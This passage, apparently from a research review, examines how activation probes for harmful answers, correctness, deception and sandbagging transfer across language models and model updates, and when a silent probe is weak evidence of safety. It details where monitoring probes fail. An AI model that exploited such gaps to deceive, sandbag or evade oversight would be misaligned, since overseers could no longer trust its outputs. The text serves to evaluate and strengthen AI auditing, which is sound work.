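The harmful-content test used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Each answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, two safety datasets. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled the answers, so the same prompt could have different labels for different models. The probe had to predict these labels from the answering model's activations.

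For mathematics, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right from the first 128 tokens of a solution. For trivia, it predicted the correct option in a multiple-choice question from the activations just before the model answered.

For each target, Bakker and Louizos selected the source probe that had done best on the other models in the pool. This selection requires labels from the other models but none from the target. In the table, a native probe is one trained on the target.

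| Task | Native probe, raw activations | Native probe, angles | Transferred probe, average source | Transferred probe, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Harmful answers, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct maths solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
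| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |

With a selected source, transferred probes kept an average of 85% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC for harmful content, 88% for mathematics and 91% for the correct trivia option. The figure for BeaverTails alone was 81%. Recall, the share of harmful answers that a probe catches, fell further. With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, recall dropped from 82.0% to 63.5% on BeaverTails and from 65.9% to 53.0% on Toxic-chat.

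Auditing a new model often involves new kinds of text as well. When a harmful-content probe was transferred to another model and from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat at the same time, its AUROC was only 0.651. In the opposite direction, it was 0.796.

The trivia results overstate how well the transferred probes would catch errors. Most of the models answer most of the questions correctly, so a probe can find the correct option by reading which option the model is about to choose, but such a probe can't warn that the model is about to be wrong. The ability to read that choice transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.983. If the probes rely on the model's choice, they should work well on accurate targets and fail on inaccurate ones, and they did. Across 36 combinations of target and dataset, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the transferred probes' AUROC was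 0.976. On Llama-3.2-3B, which got only 55.8% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions right, the transferred probes averaged an AUROC of 0.464, although the native probe worked well.

The same explanation fits the paper's most striking result. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-1B to predict the correct option on MMLU reached an AUROC of 0.948 on Llama-3.1-70B, close to the 0.960 of the 70B model's native probe, but only 0.682 on the 1B model itself. In the reverse direction, the 70B model's probe scored 0.505 on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that probes trained on larger models rely on richer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently. A simpler possibility is that all the probes mostly detect which option the model chose, which is usually correct for the 70B model and often wrong for the 1B model. Either way, the experiment used trivia questions, so it doesn't show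 that someone could develop a harmful-content or deception probe on a 1B model, with less compute, and reuse it on a larger one.

### Transfer to families outside the pool

Bakker and Louizos then fixed the probes and tried them on models from families that had played no part in selecting them.

| Target | Task | Native probe, angles | Transferred probe | Share of positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
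| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 0.951 | 0.792 | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 0.896 | 0.876 | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 0.856 | 0.630 | 4.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 0.869 | 0.726 | 11.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.575 | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 0.731 | 0.669 | 10.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Correct maths solution | 0.787 | 0.524 | not reported |

The harmful-content results range from 0.575 to 0.876. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because a test set of 200 answers contained only about 2 to 10 harmful ones. One of the three OLMo test sets contained no harmful answers, so its AUROC is undefined.

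The mathematics result is clearer. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, a native probe can predict a correct solution about as well as in the other models, but the transferred probe was barely better than guessing. Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its components, but the experiment cannot show whether this caused the failure. Transferred trivia probes worked well on GPT-OSS, so success with one property did not predict success with another.

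An auditor would like to predict such failures from unlabelled data, for instance from how closely two models' geometries agree. The geometries do partly agree. When Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which, an algorithm that compared only the distances between anchors matched 20.7% of them correctly across models, compared with 0.16% by chance. But agreement between two models' anchor distances only weakly predicted how well their probes transferred (rank correlation 0.146), and other similarity measures were no more reliable. A high similarity score therefore can't replace a test of the particular probe, and neither can a good stitch.

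### Deception probes across models and types of lie

A transferable probe would be most valuable for detecting deception, since a deceptive model's output may look fine. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) used relative representations with 48 anchors to transfer deception probes between three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B). The models answered 24 factual questions, once honestly and once when told to give a false answer as part of a roleplay. Across the six ordered pairs of models, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.933. When the target model lied in a bluffing game instead, the average was still 0.821.

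The prompts used to elicit lies were longer than the honest ones, so the probes might have detected length. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with an AUROC of 0.87–0.90, but transfer in the pairings with Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost 0, meaning the probe scored nearly every honest answer above nearly every lie. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, and Nyoma leaves open whether length or padding caused the change. Transfer therefore held under the length control for only one pair of model families, and the study tested only lies that the model had been told to tell.

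Deception probes can also fail on the model they were trained on. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and trained probes on three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, deception in a roleplay, and statements that contradict the model's own estimated belief. The table shows the AUROC for the 27B model.

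| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on roleplay | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Roleplay | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe scored perfectly on its own kind of deception, but most scored at or below chance on the others. One could reverse a probe that scores 0.15, but one would need labelled examples to know that it needs reversing.

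Kumar also found that in 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The first probe scored these cases just as high as the successful lies, so it had apparently learned to recognise a prompt that asks for deception. It could still help an auditor spot a model that has been told to deceive, but if a model deceives without being told to, there is no such prompt to detect.

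The same probe failed when the model's style changed. When the 27B model had to answer like a pirate, a poet or a robot, for instance, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. Kumar reports that training the probe on four styles raised it to 0.983 on four unseen ones, and concludes that narrow training data had made the probe fragile. But that experiment also used a different layer, where the probe reached 0.921 without the extra styles, so most of the recovery at this size seems to have come with the change of layer.

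These failures limit what a successful transfer between models can show. If a probe for instructed lies works in B as well as in A, it probably misses the same cases in both.

### A silent probe is weak evidence of safety

If a transferred deception probe raises no alarm on a new model, the model may be honest, or it may deceive in a way the probe doesn't detect. A transferred probe can miss information that is present in the new model. In GPT-OSS, a native probe could read information about correctness from the activations, but the transferred probe couldn't.

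*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports the same finding within one model, Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on deceptive roleplay reached an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869. When Yoo and Skapars used some labelled sandbagging examples to choose which directions in the activations the roleplay probe could use, its AUROC rose to about 0.83. The original probe had picked up information useful for detecting sandbagging, but had combined it with cues specific to roleplay.

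How strongly the absence of a flag suggests that an answer is safe depends on the probe's recall in the target model. If the probe flags 80% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones, it leaves 20% of unsafe answers and 90% of safe ones unflagged, so a safe answer is 4.5 times as likely to go unflagged as an unsafe one. If the transfer has failed and the probe flags 10% of both, both are equally likely to go unflagged, so the absence of a flag provides no evidence. The two cases can look almost identical when unsafe answers are rare, because nearly all the flagged answers are safe.

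False alarms are also easier to discover than missed harmful answers. Someone can read a flagged answer and see that it is harmless, but nobody reads the answers the probe missed unless another method finds them.

### Most alarms will be false

Even a fairly good probe produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Take 10,000 answers, of which 1% are unsafe, and a probe with 80% recall and 10% false alarms:

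- Of the 100 unsafe answers, the probe flags 80.
- Of the 9,900 safe answers, it flags 990.
- The share of correct flags is 80 ÷ (80 + 990), or about 7.5%.

With the 53% recall of the transferred Toxic-chat probes, the share would be about 5%. An audit that counted every flag as an unsafe answer would overstate the number of unsafe answers more than tenfold and still miss some of them.

A probe can still be a useful first filter. Kramár and colleagues pass cases to a language model when their probe's score is inconclusive. When they passed on about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than the probe alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also recommends using probes to filter in bulk and a language model for closer evaluation. In the example, a second check would cover 1,070 answers instead of 10,000, but those would not include the 20 unsafe answers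 that the probe missed.

All this assumes that the false-alarm rate is known, but a threshold set on the old model may give a different rate on the new one. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold fixed while replacing the model with a later version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no test's AUROC changed by more than 0.006. AUROC doesn't detect a shift common to all the scores, even though such a shift changes the false-alarm rate.

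If 1% of the answers are unsafe and a probe has 80% recall and the original false-alarm rate, about 44% of its flags would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 15.12%, at most about 6% would be correct, even if the probe caught every unsafe answer. If the scores instead drift down, the probe flags fewer answers and the model appears to have become safer.

Shire and Kim could restore the intended false-alarm rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. The prompts need to resemble the model's real traffic. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes that kept their AUROC on distilled successors of a model still flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

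### The minimum check in the target

Harmless prompts can set the false-alarm rate, but only known positives, cases where the target really shows the behaviour, can measure how many the probe misses. Suppose an auditor collects 60 of them and the probe catches all 60. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of that result is (1 − m)⁶⁰. This drops to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

With no misses among the 60 positives, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the probe misses at most about 5% of such cases. One miss would raise that limit to about 8%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 positives with no misses.

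This calculation suggests a minimum check before anyone relies on a transferred probe:

1. Reset the threshold on harmless examples from the target, including ones that sound harmful, and then leave it fixed. With 1,000 examples and a 1% target, about 10 will trigger the probe.

2. Collect at least 60 positives from the target by some method other than the probe. If the probe helps to find them, the test will leave out the cases it misses. At a rate of 1%, finding 60 in ordinary traffic means judging about 6,000 answers, so an auditor will usually need prompts that provoke the behaviour.

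3. Make the positives varied and independent. Sixty rewordings of one prompt say little about other prompts. The bound covers only the kinds of behaviour in the sample, so an audit for roleplayed lies and sandbagging needs 60 of each.

4. If the probe misses many positives, train a native probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the native probe succeeds, the transfer has failed. If it fails too, the property may be hard to read at that layer, or there may be too few examples.

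5. Repeat the check after the target is fine-tuned. Relative representations reduce the damage but don't remove it. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 0.08–0.10 of AUROC, and probes that used angles from several layers together lost 0.03–0.04.

An auditor who cannot collect positive examples can still use the probe to flag suspicious answers and then read them, but should not report an absence of flags as a finding.

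Validating a transferred probe takes about as many labelled harmful answers as training a native one. The native Toxic-chat probes were trained on 600 labelled answers, of which roughly 50 to 70 were harmful. A native probe also needs its own test set, so transfer saves the harmful answers used for training but not those used for validation.

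## From tested pairs to claims about a model family

Successfully carrying a refusal direction from one Llama model to another doesn't establish that the direction works in Llama models generally, or in language models generally. Those broader claims include models nobody has tested, and supporting them requires evidence of how much models differ, which a single pair can't provide.

### Three meanings of "family"

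The word "family" can refer to three different groups of models:

- **Sizes.** One developer trains several models of different size on the same data, as with Pythia. Each starts from its own random weights, so the models have no coordinates in common.
- **Successors.** Developers make new versions from one base model by training it further or compressing it. A successor starts from the base's weights, so coordinate 17 in the base still roughly corresponds to coordinate 17 in the successor.
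- **Models from different developers.** These may share little beyond the transformer design and a large amount of public text.

Model names don't always show these differences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has DeepSeek's name but is derived from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B come from different releases, but *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that their emotion representations are the most similarly arranged of any pair of instruction-tuned models it compares (correlation 0.919).

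*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) ranks pairs of models by expected similarity. A copy retrained from another random start should be closest to the original, followed by a base model and its instruction-tuned version, other members of the same family, and then models outside the family. Measurements follow this order only loosely. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions from seven model lines. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the two versions of a model averaged 0.801 and other pairs averaged 0.646, but the ranges overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

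Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 small models, each trained from scratch. By the last checkpoint they examined, under 6% of neurons had a close counterpart in another of the models. Switching off those neurons changed the predictions far more than switching off the others. A finding about a particular neuron may therefore fail to hold even in a retrained copy of the same model.

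### Do capable models converge?

If capable models all represented the world in the same way, a tested pair would tell us a lot about untested models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their reasons include that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution. They found that among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations, and that better language models arranged captions more like vision models arranged the matching images.

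A successful stitch cannot by itself prove this hypothesis. A stitch can succeed without convergence, as the noise senders and the XOR networks showed, and the hypothesis predicts a trend with capability, which takes many models to detect. Huh and colleagues count stitching among their evidence for the hypothesis, citing Lenc and Vedaldi as well as Bansal and colleagues, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also presents successful stitches as support. Using the hypothesis to argue that a stitch reveals shared content is therefore circular.

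The evidence that doesn't depend on stitching is mixed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of images and captions with more data. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pairs, but 0.8% among 15 million. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the drop to the test itself, because the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer together in a larger collection.

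Transfer between language models requires only that they represent text similarly, and the results for this are better. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models long captions of images from the same category. The models' rankings of which captions were most alike correlated at 0.94–0.98, even across developers. However, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) reports much lower correlations for 16 models, including some older ones, on sentences from the web. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences and only about 0.10 over the closest pairs. The two studies used texts and models too different to show which result is typical.

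Researchers also disagree about whether similarity grows with capability. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correcting for chance cut the correlation between language models' capability and their overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the trend in shared neighbours barely changed. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can itself remove a trend, because it applies to the best score from many layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, overall similarity still grew with model size, though they consider the question open.

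Two studies disagree about whether training makes language models more alike. Tang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.69 among seven trained models and 0.46 among untrained versions of them. Usama and Chang found the reverse, with 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained ones. Both used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, but only Tang and colleagues corrected it for a known bias. They showed that without the correction, two sets of random numbers can score 0.976. The bias may explain part of the disagreement but probably not all of it, since Usama and Chang's untrained models also shared more near neighbours than their trained ones.

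Usama and Chang also found that similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after. They infer that findings about how models process input should generalise, while findings about late reasoning circuits probably won't. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by transferring any circuits.

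*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. That makes a transfer worth trying but doesn't justify skipping the step of testing the finding in the target model, because the finding may concern a fine distinction on which models differ, or one that the target represents but doesn't use.

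### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

Successors are the easiest case, because a probe can run on them without a map. Marios Tsatsos tested this on four base models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Each had two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger R1 model.

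The probes learned to separate unsafe from safe requests in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts with alarming words in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type. For each group, Tsatsos trained a probe on base-model activations from the other seven, chose the layer using only those seven, and tested the probe on the group left out. Tsatsos then ran the probe unchanged on the successors.

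Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction had rotated in each successor. This direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. All scores in the table are AUROCs.

| Base model | Successor | Angle between safety directions | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
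| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

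The old probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the angle didn't predict the change. But they always fell short of the successors' own probes, by 0.006 to 0.033. A modest loss is also within the uncertainty, up to about 0.045 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

On 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, moving the probes to a successor model changed their AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.053. But the probes were already weaker on this benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.669–0.840 on the base models, compared with 0.640 for a classifier that used only the text. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones, so the threshold transferred poorly, as in Shire and Kim's tests.

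### How a direction can turn while the old probe still works

A probe measures activations along one direction, so differences at right angles to it don't affect the result. Suppose that in the base model the average unsafe prompt differs from the average safe one by (4, 0), and the probe reads the first coordinate. In a successor, the difference is (4, 2.3). The safety direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the gap along the old probe's direction is still 4, so the probe works as before. Only a new probe can use the added difference in the second coordinate.

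If the difference turns to (3.5, 2) without growing, the old probe does lose some separation. With equal, round clouds of prompts, it keeps a share equal to the cosine of the angle, about 87% at 30 degrees. This lowers AUROC only slightly, so a probe that would score 0.93 without the turn would still score about 0.90.

The measurements are closer to the first case. In all eight comparisons, the successor's own probe outperformed the base model's, so the classes had become somewhat easier to separate. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% that the angles predict. This may be because the safety direction turned partly towards directions in which prompts of the same class vary a lot, where even a new probe gains little.

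An angle of 35 degrees is also smaller than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The rotation was not specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation turned most of them by similar amounts.

### Updates that do break probes

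Duan's results with Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already instruction-tuned, were less reassuring. Duan updated the models mainly by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which Duan counted as a big drop, in 1.9% of tests after quantization, about 43% after LoRA, and 54% after LoRA on an already quantized model. After fine-tuning of any kind, AUROC was below 0.70 in about one in seven tests.

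The property a probe detects mattered as much as the update. Big drops occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detect private information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations, and 8% for Duan's refusal-compliance probe. The refusal-compliance probe was trained on XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos used, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Tsatsos's good results may not extend to other properties.

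Retraining a probe on the updated model typically recovered 98% of the loss, so most of the information was still there. Another repair needs no labels. It runs prompts through both versions and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which is a stitch trained by direct matching. In a separate test, this repair recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70 in all 111 damaged cases.

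### Counting models instead of pairs

Three models give six ordered pairs but only three independent units, so one unusual model affects four of the six results. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models, so a study can look far larger than it is. For example, Armstrong and colleagues tested 110 ordered pairs from 11 models.

A simple model shows what extra pairs can and cannot do. Write the result of a transfer from model i to model j as

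score(i, j) = μ + sᵢ + rⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average for the family, sᵢ is how good a source model i is, rⱼ is how good a target model j is, and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. With n models there are n(n − 1) values of e to average over, but only n values of s and n of r. Testing every pair therefore does little to reduce the uncertainty about models outside the sample.

Wu and Khosla compute their error bars over the 120 pairs formed from 16 models. If all the variation came from the individual models, error bars for a claim about new models would have to be about four times as long.

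A claim about a model family should be tested by leaving out whole models, because models in a held-out pair can still influence the method through other pairs. If researchers hold out the transfer from Llama to Qwen but choose the layers using transfers from Llama to Gemma and from Gemma to Qwen, then Llama and Qwen have both affected that choice. They should fix the layer, the kind of map, the steering strength and the standard for success before using the held-out model. The method can still include calibration that doesn't require knowing the result, such as fitting the map on unlabelled text.

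Besides testing probes, Duan trained a predictor of which ones would fail and compared it with simple averages from the other tests. The predictor was clearly better on unseen updates, unseen kinds of update and unseen properties, but on an unseen model its advantage fell short of the standard set in advance. The study ran 2,520 tests but used only two models, so when one was held out, the predictor had only the other to learn from.

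If several held-out models were sampled at random from the family and all pass, the calculation used earlier for a probe's miss rate also gives a 95% upper limit on the share of the family that would fail.

| Held-out models, all passing | Share of the family that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

For Tsatsos's four base models the limit would be 53%, and even that is optimistic, because three of the four belong to the Qwen2.5 line and DeepSeek made all four distilled models with one recipe. Researchers also don't sample models at random, but choose popular ones that fit on their hardware.

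### Which models to hold out

The held-out models have to vary in whatever the claim ranges over.

For a claim about model sizes, the tested pairs should include the smallest and largest models that the claim covers, because success at two neighbouring sizes may not extend to others. The small-to-large steering results described earlier are encouraging for a few directions, but they don't cover every finding. The tested pairs should also include at least one retrained copy where one exists, especially if the finding names neurons or other components.

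For successor models, the tested pairs should cover each kind of update: quantization, fine-tuning, instruction tuning and distillation. At least one update should target the property being probed, since Duan found that fine-tuning on privacy data did the most damage to the privacy probes. It also helps to check that the update changed the model, because a probe that still works on a nearly identical model hasn't really been tested. Tsatsos left out several models trained by reinforcement learning because their activations were almost identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998.

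For claims about models from different developers, the sample should include models that differ in architecture, tokenizer, training data and later training. Probes from Llama-family and other models transferred poorly to GPT-OSS, which a narrower sample could have missed. Models with a common ancestor should count as one unit, even if their names differ. A high similarity score doesn't establish common ancestry, because the scores for related and unrelated models overlapped in Tang and colleagues' results. They propose comparing how activations change from layer to layer, which distinguished related from unrelated models more reliably.

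### What each amount of evidence supports

A claim should name the models, the property and the kind of test. In the table, "works" means the finding met a standard set in advance.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A stitches into B | "A's activations can replace B's at this layer on this task." |
| The finding also works in B | "The finding holds in A and B on these data." |
| It works in all six ordered pairs of three models | "It transfers among these three models." |
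| It works in several successors of one base | "It has survived these updates to this base model." |
| It works in successors of several unrelated bases | "It usually survives these kinds of update in the bases tested; other kinds are untested." |
| It works in five held-out sizes trained on the same data | "It held in all five unseen sizes within this range." |
| It works in ten held-out models from unrelated lines | "It held in ten of ten unseen models; up to about a quarter of similar models could still be exceptions." |
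| It works in most held-out models but fails in some | "It held in this many of the models tested and failed in these." |
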